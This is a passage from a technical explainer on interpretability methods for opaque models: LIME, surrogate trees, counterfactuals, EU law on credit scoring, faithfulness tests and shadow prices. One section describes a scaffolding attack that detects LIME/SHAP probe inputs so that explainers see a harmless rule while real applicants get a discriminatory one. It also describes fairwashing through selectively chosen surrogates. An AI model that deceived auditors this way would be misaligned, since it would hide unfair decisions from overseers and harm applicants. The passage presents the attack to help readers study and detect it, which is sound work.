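A good fit doesn't settle what the surrogate means. Take a model that approves every applicant with an income above 50 (in thousands) and refuses everyone else, and an applicant with an income of 52. For a number such as income, the analyst shifts the value up and down instead of deleting it. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every income inside a window count equally and every income outside it count for nothing. With approval as 1 and refusal as 0, the least-squares lines have these slopes:

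| Incomes in the window | Slope of the fitted line, per thousand of income |
|---|---|
| 51 to 53 | 0 |
| 48 to 56 | 0.14 |
| 42 to 62 | 0.07 |
| 2 to 102 | 0.015 |

The model approves everyone with an income between 51 and 53, so the line fitted there is flat and income seems not to matter. The window from 42 to 62 includes some refusals, so its line slopes upward. All four lines are correct fits to the same model, which has only one input.

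The flat line matches the model exactly inside its window, and it is the right answer for someone who wants to know whether a raise of 500 would change anything. But an applicant would be wrong to conclude that the bank ignores income, because the model's output drops to 0 if her income falls by more than 2. The line for 42 to 62 correctly suggests that income matters, but its slope of 0.07 doesn't describe the model at any income, since the output jumps from 0 to 1 at 50 and is constant everywhere else. At the applicant's own income of 52, this line gives 0.6 and the model gives 1.

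In LIME, $\sigma$ serves as the window, and the formula doesn't determine its value. Running more altered copies wouldn't help, because the slopes differ even when the fit is exact. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) describes a three-way trade-off between how closely a local model fits, how easy it is to understand and how large an area it covers. It reports that such models can give widely varying estimates of a variable's importance even when there is only one variable.

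Another, smaller problem is that the sampling is random, so two runs use different altered copies. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to this because of the weighting, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that fitting LIME explanations involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

### A tree that imitates the whole model

A global surrogate imitates the model over the whole range of cases, so nobody has to choose a neighbourhood. To build one for a loan network, an analyst runs a large set of applications through the network and trains a small decision tree to predict the network's outputs, ignoring whether the borrowers repaid. The tree might split applicants first by whether they have missed more than one payment and then by whether their income is above 30. A manager can read it in a minute.

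The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of cases in which the tree and the network give the same answer. Fidelity is different from accuracy. If the network is right about 85% of borrowers and the tree agrees with it on 90%, the tree's accuracy could be between 75% and 95%, depending on how many of the disagreements are cases the network got right.

High fidelity can also be easy to achieve. If the network refuses 90% of applicants, a surrogate tree that refuses everyone has 90% fidelity but explains nothing about who gets a loan. An analyst should report the tree's agreement with the network separately for approvals and refusals, and for any group of applicants with an interest in the result.

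Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature can matter overall but not near a particular case, or the reverse, and that it is still hard to find readable surrogates that are faithful to a complex model everywhere. A small tree, for example, has few branches, so it tends to describe common cases and get unusual ones wrong.

### Rudin's argument from fidelity

Rudin argues that surrogates have a logical flaw that better fitting can't remove. A surrogate that matched the original model completely would make the original unnecessary, so if the original is still needed, the surrogate must be wrong somewhere. If a surrogate agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them, or the model they are meant to explain. She adds that anyone investigating an error has two models to troubleshoot.

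The first half of this argument is hard to dispute for a global surrogate. If a small tree reproduces everything a network does, the bank should use the tree.

The argument that a 10% error rate rules out trust is weaker. The bank has the outputs of both the network and the tree for every applicant, so it can see when they disagree. If the network refuses someone the tree would approve, the bank knows the tree doesn't explain the refusal and can withhold the explanation. A tenth of applicants then get no explanation, which is bad, but nobody gets one that contradicts the decision.

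The more serious errors are in the other 90%, where the two models give the same answer for different reasons. Rudin also describes these errors, which comparing outputs doesn't reveal. Her example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in all of her datasets, so a surrogate could imitate the model fairly well with a rule that predicts arrest because a person is black, even though the model doesn't use race.

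### Race in a surrogate for COMPAS

Rudin believes that something like this happened with COMPAS, the proprietary risk score used in US courts. By her account, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear surrogate to COMPAS that included race, then accused COMPAS itself of depending on race even after controlling for age and criminal history. She replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and may not use race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history.

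An invented example shows how a curve can produce this result. An opaque model gives 0, 3 and 4 points to people with zero, one and two prior arrests, and has no information about which group they belong to. An analyst fits a surrogate that is linear in prior arrests and has an extra term for group B.

| Prior arrests | Group | Model's score | Surrogate: 2 × arrests, plus 1 for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
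| 0 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | B | 3 | 3 |

The surrogate reproduces every score in the data, so its fidelity is 100%. It also adds a point for belonging to group B, although group is not an input to the model. The straight line through the group A scores passes below the model's curve at one arrest, and the group term adds the difference.

An analyst who could run the model freely could determine whether it uses race by changing race while holding arrests fixed. Outsiders can't freely do this with a proprietary score like COMPAS, so ProPublica's surrogate leaves the question open. Rudin argues that the surrogate couldn't prove that COMPAS uses race, but she doesn't claim to have proved that it doesn't.

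Rudin's objection also covers only the score's inputs. A score that doesn't use race as an input can still be higher on average for one racial group if it uses features correlated with race, and a court may have good reason to care about that. A surrogate with a race term can summarise this pattern. She proposes calling such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends", which would let people keep using them without claiming to have found the model's reasons.

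### When an approximation is enough

The newsgroup classifier is a case where an approximate explanation works well. LIME's weights pointed to the word "Posting", and the researchers then counted how often it appeared in each class. The count would have been valid even if the weights had been somewhat wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a similar error, in which a patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis in a medical dataset. Even a rough weight on the ID number would be enough to make a developer check.

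An applicant whom the bank has refused, by contrast, gets only one explanation and can't run the model. If the explanation is wrong, she may spend a year fixing the wrong thing. A surrogate with an average fidelity of 90% can still mislead her if her case is in the other 10%, or if the surrogate predicts the refusal for a reason the model didn't use.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) distinguishes tasks by their stakes. Machine learning was first developed on low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing online advertisements, where errors do little harm, while in a high-stakes decision a single error may be too many. It also matters whether the person who receives an explanation can check it. A hospital's developers can make good use of a rough surrogate even for a high-stakes model, because they can test whatever it suggests against the model and the data. A patient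 can't run those tests, so she needs an explanation that someone has already checked.

### The smallest change that gives a different result

Rudin criticises explanations that imitate a model. A counterfactual explanation instead reports one fact about the model, which anyone with access can check by running it once. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a bank that refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 and tells her that she would have got it with £45,000. If the model approves the altered application, the statement is exactly true, however complicated the model is. For the applicant with an income of 52 in the earlier example, the counterfactual is that she would have been refused with an income of 50, which gives her the threshold that the flat line did not show.

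To find the change, Wachter and colleagues reverse the training problem, so that the weights stay fixed and the computer adjusts the case:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x').$$

The person's real data are $x$, the altered data are $x'$, and $y'$ is the output they want. The first term penalises outputs that differ from $y'$, and the second penalises distance between $x'$ and $x$. In practice the computer solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$ to strengthen the first penalty, and repeats until the output is close enough to $y'$. Software that can train the model can generally also do this search.

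The answer depends heavily on the distance $d$. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network with 941 weights to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average (GPA), law school entrance exam (LSAT) score and race. They then asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. The network predicted a below-average grade for one white student with a GPA of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3.

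| How the search measures distance | GPA needed | LSAT score needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared changes | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared changes, adjusted for each feature's spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute changes, each divided by the feature's typical deviation | 2.7 | 34.9 |

The first answer is useless because no student has a GPA of 8.4. The search returned it because GPAs cover a much smaller range than exam scores. Raising the GPA by 5.7 and the exam score by 2.3 gives a squared distance of about 38, while raising the exam score alone by 16.6 gives about 276.

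Wachter and colleagues recommend the last measure as a sensible starting point:

$$d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}.$$

$\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, the median distance between people's values and the middle value. Dividing by it gives a change a small penalty if people commonly differ by that much. Adding absolute changes instead of squared ones favours solutions that change few features, so the result can fit in one sentence, such as "The student would need an LSAT score of 34.9, with everything else the same."

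For the black students in their example, the search changed race as well as the exam score. The network would have given one of them an average prediction if the student had been white and had an LSAT score of 33.5. This is direct evidence that the network's prediction for that student depends on race, which a weight in a surrogate can't provide. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the network ignores race, since the same network produced such counterfactuals for white students.

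### Many correct answers

Most refusals have several counterfactuals. Suppose a bank approves a loan if income minus debts is at least 40, and an applicant with an income of 45 and debts of 10 is refused because she is 5 short. The bank would have approved the loan if she had earned 5 more, if she had paid off 5 of her debts, or if she had done some of each to make up the 5.

If the median absolute deviation is 10 for income and 2 for debts, the extra income is at a distance of 0.5 and the repayment is at 2.5, so the search will select the extra income. But she may have enough savings to clear the debt immediately and no prospect of a raise. The distance is based on how much people differ from each other, so it is a poor guide to what one person can change.

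Wachter and colleagues accept that the closest counterfactual is not always the most helpful, and that a single one may involve only things the person can't change. They suggest giving several different counterfactuals, which the search can find by starting from different random points. But this makes the explanation longer, and whoever selects the list still decides which options the applicant hears about.

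The search can also produce unrealistic cases, as it did with the GPA of 8.4. With images, almost the same calculation produces adversarial perturbations, which are changes too small for a person to notice that alter the label a network gives a picture. Changing a few hundred pixels imperceptibly may be the smallest change that works, but it doesn't explain why the network classified the picture as a dog. Wachter and colleagues say that counterfactuals need more research before people can rely on them for this kind of data.

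### Changing the input and changing the world

A counterfactual changes one number in a file and leaves the others as they were, which people usually can't do. Suppose a model adds an applicant's income to twice her years in her current job and approves totals of at least 60. An applicant with an income of 46 and five years in her job scores 56, so the bank tells her that an income of 50 would have been enough. She moves to a job that pays 50. Her years in the job reset to zero, her total drops to 50, and the bank refuses her again. The bank's original statement was true, but it assumed that she would get the raise without changing jobs.

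Even a change that improves the score may not change the outcome. Wachter and colleagues also trained a network to predict diabetes risk and generated counterfactuals from it, such as the insulin level at which a patient's score would be 0.51. If insulin is only a sign of the disease, a treatment that changes the insulin level will change the score but may not help the patient. A counterfactual also describes only the current model, so it may no longer hold if the bank retrains its model before an applicant comes back.

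Wachter and colleagues deliberately leave causes out, arguing that accurate causal models are difficult to build and to explain to lay people, and that counterfactuals are useful without them. Their argument is convincing when the purpose is to find errors. If the bank's file shows an income of £30,000 and the applicant earns £45,000, she can see from the counterfactual that the mistake led to the refusal, without needing a theory of what makes people repay. The argument is less convincing when she wants advice, which they also intend counterfactuals to provide. For advice, they suggest changing linked features, such as income and career, together.

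### What EU law requires of a credit score

Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contained no binding right to an explanation of an automated decision, and they proposed counterfactuals as explanations that companies could provide anyway. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the law more broadly on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22.

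The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary on the case. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from Article 15 of the GDPR, and the company lost its challenge to that order. But the City of Vienna declined to enforce the order, and the court that heard CK's complaint asked the CJEU what the company had to tell her.

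The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must let them understand which of their personal data the company used and how. Neither a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. A company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse.

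The CJEU said that the Austrian court may find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed, but the CJEU did not make such information compulsory and left the national court to decide whether it is enough.

Dun & Bradstreet's formula might also be a trade secret. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the ruling, a company that believes disclosure would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law may not ban access across the board just because a trade secret is at stake.

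The CJEU's ruling affects both opaque and interpretable models without requiring either. The court objected to complex formulas, so a bank would fail the test if it published all the weights of its neural network, but one that refuses anyone with more than one missed payment in the past year could probably pass by stating that concise rule. A surrogate is easy to read, but a court might well ask whether it describes the procedure "actually applied" or only one that usually gives the same answer.

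A single counterfactual could also fall short by leaving out some of the data used. "With an income of £45,000 you would have got the loan" is true and easy to understand, but it doesn't tell the customer whether the bank also used her postcode. The CJEU requires that she be able to understand which of her data the bank used, so a careful bank would also list them.

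## Tests of whether post-hoc explanations are faithful

A US lender that refuses someone credit must send them a notice giving the principal reasons. The official interpretation of the rules requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) interpret this as requiring faithful explanations. If the lender uses an opaque model, anyone checking the notice has to change the model or its inputs and see whether the explanation and the output respond as they should.

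### Replacing the weights with random numbers

An explanation that reflects how a network works should generally change when the network changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test saliency maps, which are feature attributions for images, drawn so that the most important pixels stand out. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, they replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back, and recomputed the map after each step. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if its map looks like the original, the original probably didn't depend on what the trained network had learned.

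Another test used new networks trained on pictures with shuffled labels, so that a shoe might be labelled "shirt", until they fitted more than 95% of those labels. Such a network has memorised its training pictures and does no better than guessing on new ones. Its saliency maps should therefore differ from those of a properly trained network.

The plain gradient passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients near the end of the network to draw a coarse heat map. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that drops negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps look sharper than plain gradients, but they resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and needs no training. An early version of the paper described guided backpropagation as completely invariant to random weights. Adebayo and colleagues withdrew that claim in an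 erratum in their code repository, *sanity checks saliency*, so the maps do change to some extent when the weights are randomised.

With integrated gradients, the shape of a bird in a photograph was still visible in the maps after several blocks of layers had been given random weights. The ranking of pixels by absolute attribution also stayed similar, but the signs became scrambled almost as soon as the top layers changed. The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ in the formula helps to explain the similarity, because with a black baseline it tends to give bright pixels large attributions whatever the network computes. Someone who looks only at which parts of the map stand out could mistake a map of an untrained network for a real explanation.

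Passing this check shows only that the explanation depends on the network's weights. A method that ranked the features in exactly the reverse order of importance would also pass, because its ranking would change with the weights. Researchers still use the check as a minimum requirement. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps of a new image model.

### Tasks with a known answer

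Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a failure is also less conclusive than it looks. If the image is a handwritten digit on an empty background, a correct map for the trained network should highlight the digit. A random network may also respond mostly to the digit, because the image contains nothing else. The two maps will then look alike even if the method works perfectly.

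Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which they knew what the correct saliency map should look like and expected an untrained network's map to look different. In one task, each image combined two small photographs, one from a group that included espresso and bananas and the other from a group that included baboons and payphones. The network had to name the object from the first group, so in an image of an espresso and a baboon, only the espresso mattered. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed this test, highlighting the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the untrained one.

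Their evidence is mainly example maps judged by eye, a practice that Adebayo and colleagues warned against, though one highlighted photograph is hard to confuse with two. A more basic limitation is that the designers know which information solves the task but have to assume that the network uses it. The network for paired photographs was right only about 77% of the time, so it may have learned something else in some cases. The assumption is safer for another of their tasks, in which networks had to identify either a digit or a shape drawn beside it, because the networks were right 99% of the time.

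A method that passes such a test can find the right answer when that answer is simple and the designers know it, but it may still fail on a chest X-ray, where several signs may overlap. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation check may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, and they suggest comparing methods on artificial tasks that resemble the intended use.

### Deleting the features that an explanation lists

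Most tests leave the model alone and change the input. Suppose a model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.9, and an explanation lists the applicant's debts and missed payments as the reasons. A tester can delete those features and see how far the probability falls, or delete everything else and see whether it holds up. Shanklin and colleagues trace the standard versions of both measurements to work by DeYoung and colleagues on text classifiers:

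$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R}).$$

Here $s$ is the probability of the model's original answer, $R$ is the set of listed features, $x^{\setminus R}$ is the input without those features and $x^R$ is the input with only those features. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3 without the debts and missed payments, comprehensiveness is 0.6. If it is 0.85 with only those two features, sufficiency is 0.05. A good explanation has a high comprehensiveness score and, despite the name, a low sufficiency score.

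Deletion tests can mislead even for a very simple model. Suppose a model outputs "yes" if feature A or feature B is present, and the input has both.

| Features left in the input | Output |
|---|---|
| A and B | Yes |
| A only | Yes |
| B only | Yes |
| Neither | No |

Suppose features A and B are both present and either is enough to produce a model's output. Deleting only one of them changes nothing, so a test that deletes one feature at a time rates both as unimportant, although together they are the whole reason for the output. Shapley's formula gives each feature half the credit, because it averages over the orders in which the features can be added, and whichever comes first adds everything. The single-deletion test would count this sensible attribution as a failure.

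If an input contains features A and B, and either alone is enough for the model to answer "yes", an explanation that lists both gets the best possible scores. With "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, its comprehensiveness is 1 and its sufficiency is 0. An explanation that lists only A also gets the best possible sufficiency score, because A alone produces a "yes". But it gets the worst possible comprehensiveness score, because B still produces a "yes" when A is removed.

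Real data often contain overlaps like this. A bank's file may record the same late payment in two columns, and a legal document may state the decisive fact twice. Deleting features in pairs would solve the problem for two overlapping columns but not for three. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since 20 features have 190 pairs but about a million subsets.

### Inputs that the model has never met

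Deletion tests, like SHAP's interventional rule, can run the model on inputs unlike its training data, and its response to them may reveal little about how it handled the original input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats attributions as faithful only if they predict the effects of changing the input and the model's training covered inputs changed in that way. Most opaque models that people want to explain don't meet the second condition.

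A study of legal documents shows how this can make the results unclear. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained LegalBERT, a language model for legal text, to predict which human rights articles an applicant accused a state of violating. They also trained a version with an extra penalty intended to reduce stereotyping, then compared SHAP explanations of the two. To measure sufficiency, they kept the words with the largest attributions and replaced the rest with a placeholder for hidden text.

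The penalty worsened sufficiency in all five training runs. On average, the score rose from 0.129 to 0.160 with 1% of the words kept, and from 0.128 to 0.180 with 10% kept. Comprehensiveness hardly changed. So whether the penalty appears to make the explanations less faithful depends on which measure is used.

For the original model, keeping 10% of the words instead of 1% improved sufficiency only from 0.129 to 0.128. The model reads at most 512 words or word fragments, so 1% is at most about five, and even at 10%, nine tenths of the text is placeholders. The score may depend more on how the model reacts to such strange text than on which words SHAP selected. El Kacemi and colleagues leave open whether the model's reasoning changed and suggest further tests that don't hide words. They estimated the SHAP values from only 128 altered copies per document, which is few for so many words, but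 sufficiency also got worse with integrated gradients, which doesn't need such copies.

Deletion scores are also easy to read backwards. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, tested SHAP and LIME on models that classify malnutrition in the regions of Madagascar. Their fidelity score is 1 minus the relative change in the output after deleting the top features. A score near 1 therefore means that the deletion changed almost nothing, but they interpret it as evidence that the features matter. For LIME on a neural network, deleting the top three features gives 0.984, which they count as a success even though the output moved by less than 2% on average.

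For another of their models, the score is 0.620 whether they delete 3 or 82 of the 83 features. They conclude that the model is too confident for the score to distinguish good explanations from bad ones. By their formula, the score could also be constant because the three features that SHAP ranks highest account for almost all of the change, which would be a good result for SHAP.

### Three criteria with three different winners

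Some criteria test the attribution's numbers instead of a list of features. One of these, called infidelity, treats the attribution as a forecast of what will happen when someone changes the input:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\big)^2\Big].$$

Here, $I$ is a random change to the input, drawn from a set that the tester chooses. The term $\phi^\top I$ is the fall in the output that the attributions $\phi$ predict, and the square bracket is the actual fall. Low infidelity is good because it means the two are close.

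Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. They build a model with four features that outputs 20 when all four are present. Deleting one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They compare three attributions, each with a different pair of top-ranked features.

| Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
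|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The attribution in the top row is 12, 3, 2 and 1, so it exactly predicts the effect of deleting any one feature. But the output is only 1 when just features 1 and 2 are present, so this attribution has the worst sufficiency score. Feature 1 has a large effect when the other features are all present, but very little when only feature 2 is. The attribution in the middle row scores best on sufficiency, and the one in the bottom row scores best on comprehensiveness.

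The proof uses an invented model, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen. There is some evidence that they are common. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes work by Tomsett and colleagues, who found that several popular faithfulness scores correlate only weakly and that the method that ranks highest on one score often ranks lowest on another.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the criteria disagree because they test different claims. "The model refused you because of your debts and missed payments" could mean that the refusal depended on those features or that they were enough to cause it. A list of features doesn't show which is meant, so a tester has to decide before choosing a score. On this view, it makes little sense to call an explanation 80% faithful without saying what it was supposed to predict.

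### SHAP and LIME on equally accurate models

Testers can also check whether explanations match models' behaviour across many models of the same data. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, trained 85 models to predict Californian house prices and 85 to predict quality scores for red wine. For each task, they kept every model whose average squared error was within 15% of the best, called a Rashomon set, which left 16 models for housing and 27 for wine. They explained each model with SHAP and LIME, shifted individual features by a fixed amount and counted how often the predictions failed to move as expected.

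| Expected behaviour | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the top feature moves the prediction more than shifting the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models have the same top feature, shifting it moves both predictions the same way | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each responds more to its own | 76% | 72% | 66% | Too few cases |
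| The two largest attributions have the same ratio as the effects of shifting those features | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

*The percentages are violation rates, so lower is better.*

SHAP and LIME usually pass the easy test of distinguishing the most important feature from the least important one. Ranking all the features is harder. On the housing data, the rank correlation between the attributions and the measured effects averaged 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME, where random attributions get about 0 and a perfect match gets 1. On the wine data, it was only about 0.3 for both. Spieker and colleagues suggest that the wine features are harder to rank because the 11 chemical measurements are correlated. On average, 26% to 33% of the features with the lowest attributions still had a noticeable effect on the prediction or the explanation.

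The size of an attribution was a poor predictor of the size of the effect. For SHAP, this is partly because the values measure a difference from the average, which need not match the effect of a further change that the test measures. Spieker and colleagues accept that a violation need not mean that the explainer has failed. But anyone who assumes that an attribution twice as large means twice the effect would often be wrong.

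The violations in the third row affect at most 12% of model pairs, but they matter to someone who compares explanations to find out how two models differ. When SHAP gave two models different top features, the models' responses seldom differed correspondingly, and the results were close to what random attributions would give. LIME gave all 27 wine models the same top feature in almost every case. One feature may really dominate, or LIME may smooth away differences between the models, but the experiment doesn't show which.

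### When methods agree with each other

Explanation methods often disagree, which is a problem for users who have no time for these tests and instead run several methods and trust whatever they agree on. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, by Krishna and colleagues, examines such conflicts. A simple measure of agreement is the share of top-five features that two explanations have in common. If SHAP and LIME share only two, the bank has to decide which three others to mention to the applicant. Such a conflict doesn't prove that either method has made a mistake.

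Agreement between two explanation methods doesn't prove that they are faithful. SHAP and integrated gradients give identical attributions for a linear model with independent features if both use the population average as the baseline, so running the second method adds no evidence.

Xie and Al-Moubayed found that explanation methods agreed better with each other than with measured effects in GPT-2 Small, an old and small language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the numbers in one layer of the model as a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given text. They then trained a simple classifier to judge from these features whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP to explain the classifier. They measured the features' effects by altering them inside GPT-2 and checking how much this changed the score it gave "wonderful" relative to "awful".

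Averaged over many reviews, SHAP partly recovered which features mattered. Across 116 features, the rank correlation between the size of the attribution and the size of the effect was 0.26 for a linear classifier and 0.28 for a small neural network. SHAP did not recover the direction of the effects. Its correlations were −0.05 and −0.16, neither statistically distinguishable from zero, compared with 0.41 for the linear classifier's own weights.

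For the linear classifier, this failure results largely from how SHAP values are calculated. A feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Over a large sample of reviews, those differences nearly cancel, so the sign of the averaged SHAP value is mostly sampling noise. The result is a good reason not to average signed SHAP values, but weaker evidence against using SHAP on individual reviews. Still, individual values did only slightly better. Among features active in a given review, their correlation with direction was 0.14 for the linear classifier and 0.09 for the network.

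Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew which features had changed. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one about 79% of the time. When they deleted the only emotional word, the figure was 52%, about the same as guessing. GPT-2's preference still moved in the right direction after 77% of these deletions, so the deleted word usually had an effect that SHAP failed to locate.

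SHAP explained the classifier, but the experimenters measured effects in GPT-2. If the two use the features differently, SHAP could be faithful to the classifier and still do badly in the experiment. The results also come from one layer of one model on one task.

### Explanations made to mislead

A developer may choose a bad test by accident, but can also deliberately design the model or the explanation to pass. Slack and colleagues' 2020 attack works on both SHAP and LIME because both methods query the model with altered copies of a case, which often look artificial. The attacker adds a detector for such copies, so that the model applies a harmless rule to them and a discriminatory rule to real applicants. The explanation then describes the harmless rule, even though the model doesn't use it for real applicants.

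A deletion test might not expose this, because its inputs are artificial too. If the harmless rule uses income, SHAP will rank income highly, and deleting income may well change the output. An auditor is more likely to catch the trick by comparing decisions for real applicants who are similar except for race.

In fairwashing, a company makes an unfair model look fair by choosing a favourable explanation, without changing the model. Suppose a lender's model refuses all 100 applicants from one district and approves all 100 from another. In the first district 90 applicants earn less than 30,000, and in the second 10 do. The lender publishes a surrogate that refuses anyone earning less than 30,000 and approves everyone else. The surrogate doesn't use the applicant's district, but it matches the model on 180 of the 200 applications, so its fidelity is 90%.

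Every number the lender reports would be true. The evidence against the lender is in the 20 mismatches, where ten people with higher incomes were refused and ten with lower incomes got a loan, with each decision following the applicant's district. An outsider who sees only the published rule and its fidelity can't identify these cases. Shanklin and colleagues also note that when several explanations are defensible, a company can choose one that is hard to contest. For instance, it could try several SHAP baselines and keep the result it likes best.

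### Choosing a test for a purpose

A defender of post-hoc explanations can accept all these results and still argue, following Jacovi and Goldberg, that an explanation only has to be faithful enough for its intended use. On the housing data, SHAP's top feature mattered more than its bottom feature 94% of the time. That is good enough for a developer deciding which column to inspect first, but not for telling homeowners how much a change would add to the price. The impossibility theorems for attributions don't refute this argument, because they concern the worst case, while a test measures a particular model.

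The reply works only if someone has tested the explanation for that purpose. Shanklin and colleagues show what such testing involves for US credit notices, using a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed. The procedure compares a refused applicant with an approved reference applicant, uses Shapley's method to divide the difference in their scores among the factors, and reports those with the largest shares.

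Shanklin and colleagues give the example of an applicant with a short credit history who uses a large part of her available credit. Together these two factors raise her risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley's method splits the 4 equally, assigning 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. But correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If her file overstates how much credit she uses, the notice would not prompt her to check that figure.

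Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this notice but fail in the "A or B" case, where a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a rule that handles both cases, but they recommend comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified, since the notice should help her see where her application fell short. The illustration in the Wells Fargo proposal instead uses a reference applicant whose value for every feature is favourable, at the 75th percentile.

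## What an optimisation model reveals about its own answer

Testing an explanation of an opaque model takes experiments, but a few lines of arithmetic can be enough to test an explanation of a linear programme's answer. A linear programme is the simplest common kind of optimisation model. Its objective and constraints are weighted sums, and its variables can take fractional values. When a solver finds the best plan, it normally also finds a dual value for each constraint, which measures how much the objective would improve per unit if that limit were relaxed slightly. Together, the dual values prove that no other plan does better.

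### A workshop with two limits

Suppose a workshop earns 30 on each chair and 40 on each table. A chair takes one hour of labour and three planks of wood, and a table takes two hours and two planks. The workshop has 40 hours and 60 planks a week. If it makes $c$ chairs and $t$ tables, the model is

$$\max\; 30c + 40t \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + 2t \le 40,\quad 3c + 2t \le 60,\quad c,\,t \ge 0.$$

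On a graph of chairs against tables, the possible plans fill a four-sided shape. The objective is a weighted sum, so at least one corner must be a best plan.

| Plan | Hours used | Planks used | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 chairs | 20 | 60 | 600 |
| 20 tables | 40 | 40 | 800 |
| 10 chairs and 15 tables | 40 | 60 | 900 |

The best plan is 10 chairs and 15 tables. It uses every available hour and plank, so both limits are called binding constraints.

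### What an hour and a plank are worth

With 41 hours and the same wood, the two limits meet at 9.5 chairs and 15.75 tables. The workshop makes half a chair less, which costs 15, and three quarters of a table more, which earns 30, so the extra hour adds 15. This is the shadow price of labour, the change in the best objective value for each unit added to the limit. Similarly, a 61st plank adds half a chair and removes a quarter of a table, so the shadow price of wood is 5.

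It's quicker to get both prices at once. At the right prices, the labour and wood in each product are worth exactly what the product earns:

$$y_L + 3y_W = 30, \qquad 2y_L + 2y_W = 40,$$

which gives $y_L = 15$ and $y_W = 5$.

At these prices, the 40 hours are worth 600 and the 60 planks are worth 300, which accounts for all 900. SHAP values also add up to a known total, but they needn't predict the effect of changing anything, whereas a shadow price predicts the effect of a small change. The totals are easier to misread, because they value every unit at the price of one more. The 600 for labour isn't what the workshop would lose if all its workers left. Without labour it would make nothing and lose the whole 900, and the same is true of wood.

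The prices can also explain why a product is missing from the plan. Suppose the workshop could make a stool from one hour and one plank and earn 18. The hour and the plank are already worth 20 in chairs and tables, so each stool would lower earnings by 2. Jensen and Bard call this test "pricing out" a new variable in *Sensitivity Analysis*, a textbook supplement. It doesn't require solving the model again.

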